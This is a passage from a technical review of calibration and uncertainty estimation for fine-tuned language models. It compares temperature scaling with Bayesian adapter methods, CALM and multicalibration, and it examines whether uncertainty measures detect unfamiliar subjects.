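| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.53 | 2.18 | 17.8 | 25.1 | 2.2 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.85 | 1.42 | 5.8 | 9.5 | 2.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.48 | 1.98 | 11.2 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.00 | 6.44 | 33.5 | 27.4 | 5.6 |

For Llama and Vicuna, the Alpaca temperature was below 1, so it made overconfident models more confident. The mismatch here is more extreme than a change of subject. Jin and colleagues mention in an appendix that in multiple-choice questions made from Alpaca, the correct answer is always A and the wrong options are trivial. If they fitted the temperatures on such questions, the models may have been right almost every time, which would favour a low temperature.

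### Bayesian Adaptation Gym

Temperature scaling takes so little compute that more complicated methods ought to beat it. Samplawski and colleagues tested this in June 2026 with Bayesian Adaptation Gym, a benchmark that runs nine methods in the same software. Two are ordinary fine-tuning with and without weight decay, and a third adds temperature scaling to the version without weight decay. The other six average over several sets of adapter weights: dropout, an ensemble of ten separately trained adapters, Laplace-LoRA, BLoB, ScalaBL and TFB.

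The text models were Qwen3 in five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the image models were Qwen3-VL with 2, 4 and 8 billion. The researchers trained rank-8 adapters for 5,000 steps with four questions per step, ran each experiment with four random seeds, and drew ten samples for the methods that need them. They copied each method's settings from its original code, which may disadvantage some methods on these newer models. Colin Samplawski, the lead author, also led the work on ScalaBL, so results that favour ScalaBL deserve a little more caution than those that favour temperature scaling.

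These are the NLLs after training and testing on OpenBookQA:

| Method | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adapter | 1.21 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Single adapter with temperature scaling | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| BLoB | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| ScalaBL | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| TFB | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
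| Ten adapters | 1.06 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

From 1.7B upwards, temperature scaling and BLoB are practically tied. 14B is the only size at which other methods, ScalaBL and the ensemble, clearly outperform temperature scaling. Temperature scaling needs one pass through the model for each question, while the sampling methods need ten. Its main drawback is that it needs extra labelled data. It uses OpenBookQA's 500 validation questions to fit T, whereas BLoB and ScalaBL learn their noise from the training questions alone.

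### Headroom

Samplawski and colleagues attribute this result to a lack of headroom, or room for fine-tuning to improve on the base model. Qwen3-8B answered 91.2% of ARC-Challenge questions correctly before fine-tuning and 91.8% after. However, their detailed results list 91.2% accuracy and the same NLL both before and after, so the gain may be zero. They also found little headroom on ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA and BoolQ. On the small Winogrande set, by contrast, fine-tuning raised accuracy by 25 percentage points.

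When headroom is low, the fine-tuning questions teach the model little that it didn't already know. Methods that average over adapter weights represent uncertainty about what the adapter has learned, so they can add little here. What remains is mostly to correct the inflated scores, and a single number can do that. Bayesian adaptation then becomes what the paper calls "a very expensive and complex in-distribution calibration process".

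But averaging doesn't always help when headroom is high. On the task of matching formulas to graphs, fine-tuning greatly improved accuracy but left hardly any overconfidence to correct. With temperature scaling, the single adapter had an NLL of 0.09, compared with 0.10 for BLoB and 0.14 for ScalaBL.

On MathVerse, ordinary fine-tuning hardly improved accuracy (51.3%), but ScalaBL reached 58.4% and the ensemble 57.1%. An estimate of the room for improvement based on one training method can therefore be too low for another.

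### From OpenBookQA to MMLU

Temperature scaling should be least reliable when the subject changes, because it applies the temperature fitted on OpenBookQA to every question. The table shows the same models' average NLL over Samplawski and colleagues' five MMLU subjects, calculated from their published results.

| Method | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adapter | 1.72 | 1.38 | 1.60 | 1.24 | 1.25 |
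| Single adapter with temperature scaling | 1.26 | 1.14 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| BLoB | 1.25 | 1.15 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| ScalaBL | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| TFB | 1.43 | 1.24 | 1.15 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 1.46 | 1.23 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Ten adapters | 1.55 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 1.08 | 0.68 |

Temperature scaling performs about as well as the other methods on the small models and has the lowest average on the three larger ones. Its lead over ScalaBL is only 0.02 to 0.05, and with about 100 questions per subject, it could easily disappear on a different set of questions. Its lead over BLoB on the 14B model is much larger.

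The better method varied by subject, which the averages don't show. On biology, the easiest of the five, ScalaBL did better than temperature scaling at 8B (0.30 against 0.39) and 14B (0.24 against 0.30). On physics, temperature scaling did better at both sizes.

The ECE results are similar. For the 14B model, ECE averaged over the five subjects was 20.8 points for the single adapter, 10.9 with temperature scaling, 12.8 for both ScalaBL and the ensemble, and 17.1 for BLoB. Temperature scaling had an ECE of 3.1 in-domain, so calibration still looks worse on the new subjects. But test sets this small inflate ECE, so we can't tell from these results how much of the 10.9 is actual miscalibration.

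The temperature may have transferred so well because fine-tuning had little room to improve the model's answers. If those answers depend mostly on what the model learned in pretraining, fine-tuning may have scaled up the scores by a similar factor on every subject. Testing this would require fitting a separate temperature for each subject and comparing the values.

#### A poor test or a useful one?

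Samplawski and colleagues consider this a poor test of how models handle unfamiliar data. The Laplace-LoRA, TFB and ScalaBL papers, including one Samplawski co-wrote in 2025, used it or versions of it to show that their methods improve on a single adapter.

In the 2026 benchmark, BLoB, ScalaBL and temperature scaling each had a lower NLL than the uncorrected single adapter in all 25 combinations of model size and subject. Temperature scaling lowers confidence everywhere without representing uncertainty about the weights, and its gains were the same size. The gains from BLoB and ScalaBL are therefore weak evidence that averaging detects unfamiliar subjects.

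The critics' account doesn't explain all the results either. If the test only measured what the base model knows, the methods should all score about the same. Their accuracy is nearly the same, but their NLL differs. At 4B, TFB scored 1.15 and ScalaBL 0.83, so the test does reveal differences in calibration. Low headroom also doesn't explain ScalaBL's advantage on biology.

The objection is strongest against using the test to judge how well an adapter's new knowledge carries over. It matters less for judging whether a fine-tuned model's confidence can be trusted on another subject, because overconfidence does the same harm whether the model learned its answers in pretraining or fine-tuning.

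### Where averaging over weights may do more

#### Small training sets

Winogrande comes with training sets of different sizes and one shared test set. Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on four of them and measured the NLL:

| Training questions | 160 | 640 | 2,558 | 10,234 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adapter | 3.03 | 2.61 | 1.42 | 0.36 |
| Single adapter with temperature scaling | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
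| BLoB | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| ScalaBL | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.34 |

They conclude that Bayesian methods are most useful when the training set is small. This is true compared with an uncorrected adapter, but temperature scaling had the lowest NLL on the two smallest sets. Training for 5,000 steps amounts to 125 passes through a set of 160 questions but only about 2 through a set of 10,234, so shorter training on the small sets might have removed much of the overconfidence.

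Temperature scaling also had an unrealistic advantage here, because its validation set contained 30,164 labelled questions, most of which would normally be used for training. BLoB and Laplace-LoRA came fairly close to the same NLL without using any of these validation questions, which makes them more attractive when labels are scarce.

With the largest training set, temperature scaling slightly raised the NLL at all five model sizes, for example from 0.70 to 0.75 for the 0.6B model. The temperature is a single number and can hardly overfit 30,164 validation questions, so those questions probably differ from the test questions. They came from the part of Winogrande's biggest training set that the smaller sets leave out. A temperature fitted on validation questions can therefore be wrong for the test questions even within one benchmark.

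#### Noisy images

In the experiment with noisy medical images, Qwen3-VL-8B answered yes/no questions. At the highest noise level, Samplawski and colleagues measured the predictive entropy of the wrong answers, which is highest when the model gives yes and no equal probability. Ordinary fine-tuning gave low entropy, so the model was confident in its mistakes. BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace-LoRA all gave much higher entropy. Samplawski and colleagues describe temperature scaling as competitive here as well.

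With two options, any temperature above 1 raises the entropy of every answer that isn't already an even split, whether the image is clean or noisy. High entropy on noisy images therefore isn't enough to show that a method detects the noise. A stronger test would compare how much entropy rises from clean to noisy images.

#### Choosing which questions to label

Averaging had its clearest advantage in active learning, where the model's uncertainty determines which questions people label next. The researchers began with ten random questions from the formula-matching task. In each round they trained a new adapter for 1,000 steps, scored 1,000 random unlabelled questions, and added the ten highest-scoring ones to the training set. The score was predictive entropy for single adapters, with or without temperature scaling, and the amount of disagreement among the sampled adapters for the averaging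 methods.

All the averaging methods except Laplace-LoRA had a lower NLL than the single adapters, and ScalaBL did especially well. Temperature scaling helps little in active learning. It changes all the entropies but hardly changes which questions have the highest, so it selects mostly the same questions as the uncorrected adapter. It also needs labelled validation questions, while active learning aims to reduce the amount of labelling.

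The experiment doesn't show whether a method does better because it chooses better questions or because it trains better on the questions it chooses. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that ScalaBL trains better, because its small number of random values may limit overfitting when there are few examples. Giving every method the same questions in the same order would settle this.

### Learning the correction during training

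Jin and colleagues propose CALM as an alternative to fitting a temperature afterwards. It gives every token y in the vocabulary its own multiplier d and shift l:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{d_y s_y + l_y}}{\sum_j e^{d_j s_j + l_j}}$$

If all the multipliers are equal and all the shifts are zero, this is ordinary temperature scaling. Otherwise, CALM can lower the confidence of one answer letter more than another, and can change the chosen answer.

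CALM uses bilevel optimisation, in which one problem is nested inside another. The inner problem is to train the adapter to answer the training questions correctly with the current multipliers and shifts. The outer problem is to adjust the multipliers and shifts so that predictions on separate validation questions are as uncertain as possible, while keeping the adapter close to the inner problem's best solution. The outer step doesn't need the correct answers to the validation questions. Solving both problems exactly would require second derivatives over the whole adapter, so the program approximates the inner solution with 20 ordinary training steps. A full run takes about two hours on one graphics processor, compared with less than a minute for temperature scaling.

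When the authors trained on Alpaca and tested on the mixed benchmark, CALM lowered the ECE of all four models:

| Model | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, CALM | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 17.8 | 10.5 | 66.8% | 64.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 5.8 | 3.8 | 44.7% | 45.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11.2 | 8.8 | 59.7% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 33.5 | 8.2 | 59.8% | 51.6% |

It beat the Alpaca temperature on every model except OLMo. However, Mistral lost 8 points of accuracy, and its ECE was unstable. Over three random seeds, Mistral's ECE averaged 14.9 with a standard deviation of 12.1, and Llama's averaged 11.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The ECEs in the paper's list of selected settings exactly match those in the table above, so the learning rates may have been chosen on the test questions. That would make the results look better than they would be on an unseen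 benchmark.

Temperature scaling worked better than CALM on all four models when labelled questions from the target benchmark were available. CALM trained on that benchmark had an ECE of 17.5 on Llama and 25.3 on Mistral, compared with 2.2 and 5.6 for temperature scaling. CALM has an advantage only when no suitable labelled questions are available.

### Separate corrections for groups of questions

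If subjects need different corrections, another solution is to fit one for each. Multicalibration requires confidence to match accuracy within every group of questions on a list, and the groups may overlap. For a group g, the squared calibration error is

$$K(g) = \sum_v P(f = v \mid g)\,\bigl(v - \text{acc}(v, g)\bigr)^2$$

where f is the model's confidence and acc(v, g) is its accuracy on the questions in g that it answers with confidence v. The fitting program looks for the combination of group and confidence level whose correction would help most. Suppose the model is 80% confident on 200 history questions and gets 65% of them right. The program changes its confidence on those questions to 65% and then looks for the next largest error. It stops when all the remaining errors are small.

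In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) applied this to Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning it. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering. They then asked it in a separate prompt whether the answer was correct, and used the probability of "True" relative to "False" as its confidence. They sorted MMLU questions into 39 overlapping topics with a program that groups similar texts, so the topics don't exactly match MMLU's subjects.

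On the worst topic, the squared calibration error was 0.382 before correction, a typical gap of 62 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Applying a single correction to all questions reduced the error to 0.061 (25 points), and correcting each topic separately reduced it to 0.031 (18 points). Most of the improvement came from the single correction. The additional gain from correcting by topic is uncertain because the two corrected figures have error margins of 0.020 and 0.017.

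A topic can also look well calibrated when the model's confidence is wrong on most of its questions. After the topic corrections, one group of computer security answers had an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. Only 50.0% of these answers were right when the model's written reasoning had treated more than one option as plausible, compared with 90.6% of the others, although average confidence was about 76% in both cases. The percentages imply only 34 and 53 answers, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

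The same pattern appeared in other topics. Fedorova and colleagues looked at six, including nutrition, human geography and applied ethics, and compared answers to which the model had initially given 90% to 100% confidence. After the overall correction, confidence in every topic was too high when the reasoning expressed uncertainty and too low when it didn't. The researchers therefore defined ten more groups by features of the reasoning, such as whether the model corrected itself or admitted to guessing, and had another language model sort the answers into these groups.

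These groups were also useful on other benchmarks. The table shows the Brier score on MMLU after fitting the corrections on different benchmarks. The score runs from 0 to 1 here because it measures a single probability. Without any correction, it was 0.233. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and TriviaQA and PopQA ask for short factual answers.

| Corrections fitted on | Model's accuracy there | One overall correction | By topic | By reasoning |
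|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83% | 0.137 | 0.127 | 0.113 |
| MMLU-Pro | 75% | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.118 |
| TriviaQA | 62% | 0.195 | 0.185 | 0.128 |
| PopQA | 21% | 0.439 | 0.432 | 0.240 |

The corrections perform worse the further the model's accuracy on the benchmark used to fit them is from its accuracy on MMLU. When fitted on PopQA, all of them are worse than no correction. The model gets most PopQA questions wrong, so the program learns to lower the model's confidence drastically, which is a mistake on MMLU. Topic corrections hardly help, because a new benchmark's questions may not fit the old topics and the model's accuracy on a topic can change. Corrections based on the model's reasoning transfer much better, but the fine-tuned models in most subject-split experiments give only an answer letter, so these corrections can't be used for them.

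## Whether uncertainty reveals an unfamiliar subject

On a new subject, a fine-tuned model's uncertainty could help users spot answers that are probably wrong, or it could show that the question comes from outside the subjects used for fine-tuning. These uses differ because pretraining covers most subjects. A model fine-tuned on physics should therefore be confident about many history questions and unsure about hard physics ones.

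*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) says that epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty from missing knowledge, should be low inside the training set and high outside it. According to *probly* (2026), researchers most often use the detection of unfamiliar data as a proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty. They usually report AUROC, which here is the chance that a random question from an unfamiliar subject gets a higher uncertainty score than a random question from the training subject. A value below 0.5 means that the model tends to be more uncertain about the training subject.

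### Splitting entropy into two parts

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$$

It is zero when one answer has all the probability, and reaches its maximum when all answers are equally likely (0.69 for two options and 1.39 for four). For an ensemble of N adapters with average prediction p̄, the predictive entropy splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H(p_n) + \text{MI}$$

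The first part is the average entropy of the members' predictions, which papers call aleatoric uncertainty and attribute to the question itself. The second part is the mutual information, which papers treat as epistemic uncertainty. It is zero when all members give the same probabilities and grows as they disagree more.

Here are three cases with two adapters and two answer options:

| Adapter 1 | Adapter 2 | Predictive entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
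|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

The first two cases have the same average prediction, so predictive entropy doesn't distinguish them. In the first, each adapter gives a fairly high probability to one answer, but the adapters favour different answers. In the second, every adapter divides its probability about evenly between the answers. In the third, the adapters all give a high probability to the same answer, and both measures are low whether or not that answer is right.

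Before training, every ensemble member gives the same answers as the base model, so the mutual information is zero on all subjects. Any later disagreement among members therefore comes from fine-tuning.

### Three ensembles of Mistral-7b

In 2024, Balabanov and Linander tested these measures across subjects. They trained one ensemble of five Mistral-7b adapters on CommonsenseQA, one on MMLU's STEM questions and one on its social science questions. For each ensemble, they used AUROC to score how well the measures separated new questions from the dataset it was trained on from new questions from the other two datasets.

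As expected, the CommonsenseQA ensemble usually had higher entropy and mutual information on MMLU questions, and the difference was clearer for STEM than for social sciences. But the AUROC was not close to 1, so uncertainty on many MMLU questions was no higher than on CommonsenseQA ones. The paper describes the results for the social science ensemble as "somewhat similar".

The STEM ensemble's members disagreed most about their own subject, and its AUROC was below 0.5 on both measures. Mutual information would therefore have flagged STEM as the unfamiliar subject.

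Balabanov and Linander attribute this to the inherent difficulty of STEM for this type of model. Their example of an architectural limit is asking a language model for the square root of 123456789. The question has a definite answer and the model can parse it, but the model may be unable to compute the answer, and more training may not help.

The mutual information result may depend on very small differences in how much the ensemble members disagree. For the ensembles trained on MMLU, averaging five adapters gave no significant improvement over a single one, so the members probably produced nearly the same probabilities. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a tiny but consistent difference in disagreement can move it well away from 0.5.

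#### How the measures change during training

The CommonsenseQA ensemble was also evaluated after one, three and six passes through its training data, and its loss on new CommonsenseQA questions was lowest after three. At that point, many of its wrong answers on STEM had high entropy and low mutual information, like the second case in the table, which means the adapters made similarly uncertain predictions. Its wrong answers on social sciences had a more moderate spread of entropy, with similar mutual information.

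After six passes, the ensemble had overfitted. On STEM questions, mutual information had risen more for wrong answers than for right ones, but many still had high entropy and low mutual information. On social science questions, entropy had fallen as confidence rose, and the questions that still had high entropy now varied widely in mutual information. Balabanov and Linander interpret this as the model forgetting the confusing social science questions faster than the confusing STEM ones.

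This fits their view that STEM is hard for the architecture, but it would also happen if Mistral-7b hadn't learned enough science in pretraining. All five adapters would share that gap, and training on CommonsenseQA would do little to fill it. A larger model with the same architecture might do much better.

The amount of disagreement on a fixed set of questions depends heavily on when training stops. A disagreement threshold for labelling a subject unfamiliar, if chosen after three passes through the training data, could be badly wrong after six.

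### Generalising against detecting

Wang and colleagues found a similar failure a year earlier with LLaMA-13b, using low confidence as the sign of an unfamiliar question. When they trained on one of the two MMLU groups and tested on the other, the AUROC was around or below 0.5 in both directions. Neither ensembles nor regularisation fixed this.

The researchers suspect that a model can't detect unfamiliar questions if it generalises to them. In their experiments, fine-tuning also raised accuracy on the MMLU subject group left out of training, so the adapters were learning something that helped on both groups. If training on sociology makes a model better at physics questions and more confident about them, its confidence is unlikely to drop when the subject changes.

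Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a more general version of this argument in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They point out that a classifier's uncertainty is about which label to choose, not where the input came from. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may be very sure that an aeroplane is a dog, because it only learned the features that separate cats from dogs.

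Their main experiments use images, but one uses BART, an older language model, trained on the MultiNLI benchmark to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They chose a threshold that accepted 95% of MultiNLI examples. The same threshold accepted more than 95% of examples from SNLI, which has the same task, and more than 92% from QNLI, which has a different one. Picking examples at random would have told the benchmarks apart about as well.

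Training a model to be uncertain on unfamiliar data can make it less accurate. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier to spread its probability evenly over pictures from outside its classes. It became better at detecting such pictures on most test sets, but its accuracy on altered pictures of its own classes fell by more than 10%. They advise researchers to decide whether they want a model to handle a shift in the data or flag it.

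When the subject changes within MMLU, it is usually better for a model to handle the new subject well than to flag it as unfamiliar. A law question still has one correct answer out of four, and a warning about the subject doesn't help users if the model's answer is right.

The explanation from Wang and colleagues doesn't account for the STEM ensemble's AUROC, which was below 0.5. Perfect generalisation would make the ensemble's uncertainty the same on both subjects, which would give an AUROC of 0.5.

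### The effect of difficulty

A simpler explanation is that these measures respond to how hard the questions are, whatever the subject. Suppose that an uncertainty score depends only on whether the model's answer is right. Let a be its accuracy in-domain, b its accuracy on the shifted split, and q the AUROC for separating its wrong answers from its right ones. Working through the four combinations of right and wrong answers gives

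$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{subject}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (a-b)\left(q-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If the new subject is easier than the training subject, b is larger than a and the AUROC falls below 0.5. In that case, a score that is better at catching errors is worse at detecting the new subject. The next table uses the accuracies that Wang and colleagues measured after training and testing on the same group, 41% for STEM and 60% for social sciences. It assumes that training on the other group would give about the same accuracies.

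| Training group | Shifted group | AUROC if q = 0.75 | AUROC if q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | social sciences | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| social sciences | STEM | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Difficulty alone would therefore produce an AUROC below 0.5 for a model trained on STEM, as Balabanov and Linander found, so the result does not require a special claim about the architecture. It would also make a CommonsenseQA model more uncertain on STEM questions than on social science questions.

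It does less well on LLaMA-13b. After training on social sciences, the AUROC for STEM should have been above 0.5 but wasn't. Overfitting could explain a value close to 0.5. Those models were so confident in their wrong answers that q may have been low, and when q is 0.5 the formula gives an AUROC of 0.5 in both directions. A value clearly below 0.5 in this direction would need another explanation.

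The formula also shows that an uncertainty score can have a high AUROC without containing any information about the subject. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) reports results for C-LoRA, one of the methods it tested on Llama 3.1 8B. After training on OpenBookQA, the model's accuracy was 86.9% on that benchmark, 81.6% on ARC-Challenge, 45.6% on college chemistry and 40.4% on college physics. An uncertainty score that marked every error perfectly but contained no information about the subject would have an AUROC of 0.53 on ARC-Challenge, 0.71 on chemistry and 0.73 on physics, so it would appear to detect the "large" shifts but not the "small" one.

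#### A test with easy and hard science questions

The thesis *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) provides a partial test. It uses IBM's Granite 3.1, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks. After training on OpenBookQA, the model answered questions from four other sets, and the author measured how well the entropy of the model's next-token prediction distinguished each set from OpenBookQA. The second column of results is for a version with learned random noise in the router's scores.

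| Shifted split | AUROC, ordinary router | AUROC, noisy router |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| MMLU professional law | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Medical entrance exam questions | 0.76 | 0.85 |

The two ARC sets differ mainly in question difficulty, which probably explains the increase from 0.61 to 0.69.

The law and medicine results are too high for that explanation alone. The ordinary model got 74.6% of OpenBookQA right. Even if it had guessed on every medical question, a score that depended only on whether each answer was right could not have achieved an AUROC above 0.75. Lucky guesses raise this limit to 0.83, because a right guess looks just as uncertain as a wrong one. Allowing for lucky guesses, an AUROC of 0.76 would require an accuracy below about 35% on medicine, but the same model reached 55% when trained on medical questions. The noisy router's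 AUROC of 0.85 is above even the higher limit.

Something else about these questions must raise the entropy. It could be the unfamiliar subject, but medical and legal questions also differ from OpenBookQA in length, vocabulary and source. The thesis calculates entropy over every token the model can output, so probability split between an answer letter and some other token also raises it.

Because the router is noisy, the variance of its scores can serve as a more direct measure of internal uncertainty. This variance was no better than the final entropy at detecting unfamiliar subjects, with an AUROC of 0.84 on medicine against 0.85 for the entropy.

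The ARC-Challenge results need some caution because at least one of the figures for a version trained on that benchmark is probably wrong. The thesis lists an accuracy of 88.0%, an ECE of 1.2 points and a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 0.12, but a perfectly calibrated model with that accuracy can't have an NLL below about 0.17.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The solution is similar to the one for accuracy, which was to compare models with different training on the same test questions. Write U(T → E) for the average uncertainty on test group E after training on T. The effect of unfamiliarity is then

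$$F = U(\text{social} \to \text{STEM}) - U(\text{STEM} \to \text{STEM}) + U(\text{STEM} \to \text{social}) - U(\text{social} \to \text{social})$$

Each test group appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so a constant difference in difficulty cancels, as does a general tendency of one ensemble to be more uncertain than the other. Balabanov and Linander ran each of their three ensembles on all three question sets, so their data would be enough to calculate F for every pair.

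If the measures only track difficulty, F should be close to zero, and the AUROC should fall to about 0.5 after matching questions by the probability the base model assigned to the correct answer. If uncertainty reveals an unfamiliar subject, F should be positive and the AUROC should stay above 0.5 after matching.

Good generalisation would also make F small, so separating its effect from that of difficulty requires several pairs of subjects, including some where training on one subject raises accuracy on the other and some where it doesn't. If Wang and colleagues are right, detection should work only in the pairs where accuracy doesn't rise, even among questions of equal difficulty.

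Testing the claim about architecture requires more training data, because the STEM ensemble trained on only 430 questions. If its uncertainty on new STEM questions stayed high after training on tens of thousands, while its uncertainty on other subjects stayed low, that would support an inherent limit. Repeating the test with a larger model of the same design would show whether the limit lies in the architecture or only in the model's size.

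### Does mutual information measure missing knowledge?

Even a perfect experiment would leave open whether mutual information is a good measure of ignorance. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argue in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that it measures conflict between predictions more than ignorance.

In one example, a learner has to estimate the probability of "yes" for a yes/no question. It knows nothing, so it considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible. Its total entropy is 1 bit (0.69 in the units used above), of which only 0.28 bits is mutual information, the part meant to measure the learner's ignorance. A second learner knows that the answer is either certainly yes or certainly no, and considers both equally plausible. Its total entropy is also 1 bit, but all of it is mutual information. The second learner therefore counts as more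 ignorant by this measure, although it knows more than the first.

They also object to adding the two parts together. A learner with no data should have the highest possible total and epistemic uncertainty. If both are on the same scale, the part for randomness in the data must be zero, even when the data are random. In practice, the two parts influence each other, because a model trained on little data can't estimate how random the answers are.

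Their experiments showed that the split between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the method. They trained image classifiers on rectangles and then tested them on irregular polygons. Both kinds of uncertainty rose with an ensemble of ten networks. With a Laplace approximation, the approach behind Laplace-LoRA, almost the entire increase was in mutual information.

The difference between conflict and ignorance matters a great deal for adapter ensembles because their members share the base model's gaps in knowledge. Mutual information is close to zero both when all the members spread their probability evenly and when they all choose the same wrong option. Five adapters are also too few to represent a wide range of plausible answers.

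A different problem is that more training data can make mutual information worse at detecting unfamiliar subjects. Li and colleagues observe that with unlimited in-domain data, all plausible sets of weights would converge and mutual information would disappear on all inputs, including those the model has never seen. In an experiment with three image classes, a Laplace approximation became worse at detecting other classes as its training set grew. MMLU's few hundred training questions are far from the unlimited data in this argument.

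*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) lists several competing definitions, including reverse mutual information, which swaps the two distributions in the underlying KL divergence. If two adapters predict probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), reverse mutual information is 0.51 and ordinary mutual information is 0.37. If they predict (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99), the values rise to 1.61 and 0.64. The reverse version has no upper limit, so a few extreme disagreements can dominate an average.

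Mutual information can still help in choosing which data to collect. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) concludes that such quantities can be useful for this even when they are poor estimates of what people say they measure. That fits the active learning results of Samplawski and colleagues, where most of the averaging methods did well.

### Other ways to detect unfamiliar questions

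Recent papers report better detection when the whole task changes. In *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (2026), adapters for RoBERTa-large, an older language model, learned to classify either the sentiment of short texts or the topic of news articles. Mutual information separated the sentiment tasks from news with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.81, and news from film reviews with 0.83 to 0.90. These tasks differ much more than two MMLU subjects do, yet an AUROC of 0.80 still means that in one in five pairs of a familiar and an unfamiliar text, the familiar text has the higher mutual information.

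The useful signal may come from the members' average entropy rather than from mutual information. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) trained adapters to judge whether sentences were grammatical, then tested them on paraphrases and film reviews. Mutual information differed between the tasks, but average entropy, which in theory has nothing to do with missing knowledge, separated them more clearly for the paper's own method.

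Another option is to train a separate detector on examples from inside and outside the training subjects. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* warns that such a detector will probably work well on the kinds of unfamiliar data it trained on and fail on others. For example, a detector trained to distinguish science from law might not flag medicine as unfamiliar.

A more promising approach compares the fine-tuned model with its base model. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method that uses the ratio of the probabilities the two models give to a text x:

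$$s(x) = \log p_{\text{base}}(x) - \log p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)$$

Fine-tuning on physics texts makes other physics texts more probable, which lowers s much more for physics than for law. A text that both models predict poorly gets no special penalty, so the method avoids part of the problem with difficulty.

However, this method would need a change to work in most subject-split experiments. Their training loss covers only the answer letter, so it doesn't directly train the adapter to assign higher probability to the wording of physics questions. Including the question text in the loss would address this, but it would also change the fine-tuning being studied.

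## Training a model to report its confidence, and testing it on other subjects

Most uncertainty measures so far come from the probabilities a model gives to its answers. Researchers can instead train a predictor to estimate whether an answer is correct. The predictor may be a small classifier attached to the model, or the model itself with an adapter. If the answering model is unchanged, its accuracy stays the same, and only the predictor has to generalise to new subjects.

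### From graded answers to a confidence

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained early predictors of this kind, which estimate the chance that a model will get a question right before it answers. They sampled 30 answers to each question from the model. If 20 were right, the training set included the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know".

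Let c be 1 for "I know" and 0 for "I don't know", and let q be the predictor's output. Training minimises the average of

$$L = -c\log q - (1-c)\log(1-q)$$

The average over the 30 copies of this question is lowest at q = 20/30. The loss therefore rewards calibrated probabilities on the training questions, but it doesn't control the predictor's probabilities on other subjects.

Most later studies show the predictor the answer as well as the question, and use c for whether that answer is right. There are several ways to get q. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's hidden state, the numbers inside the network after it has processed the text, and is trained without changing the model. Kadavath and colleagues added a similar output but trained the whole model along with it. The model can also be trained on a prompt like Fedorova and colleagues', which asks whether the answer is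 correct, or it can write its confidence as a number, called stated or verbalised confidence.

### Correct on average, or correct in order

A predictor can succeed on a new subject in two separate ways. Its average confidence can match the model's accuracy, or it can give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. AUROC measures the second.

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right (the numbers are invented):

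| Predictor | Confidence in the 6 right answers | Confidence in the 4 wrong answers | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cautious | 30% | 10% | 22% | 46 | 1 |

The constant predictor has a perfect expected calibration error (ECE), but it gives every answer the same confidence, so its scores can't be used to find mistakes, even after rescaling. The cautious predictor gives every right answer a higher confidence than every wrong one, although its numbers are far too low. Some labelled answers from the new subject would be enough to correct its scale.

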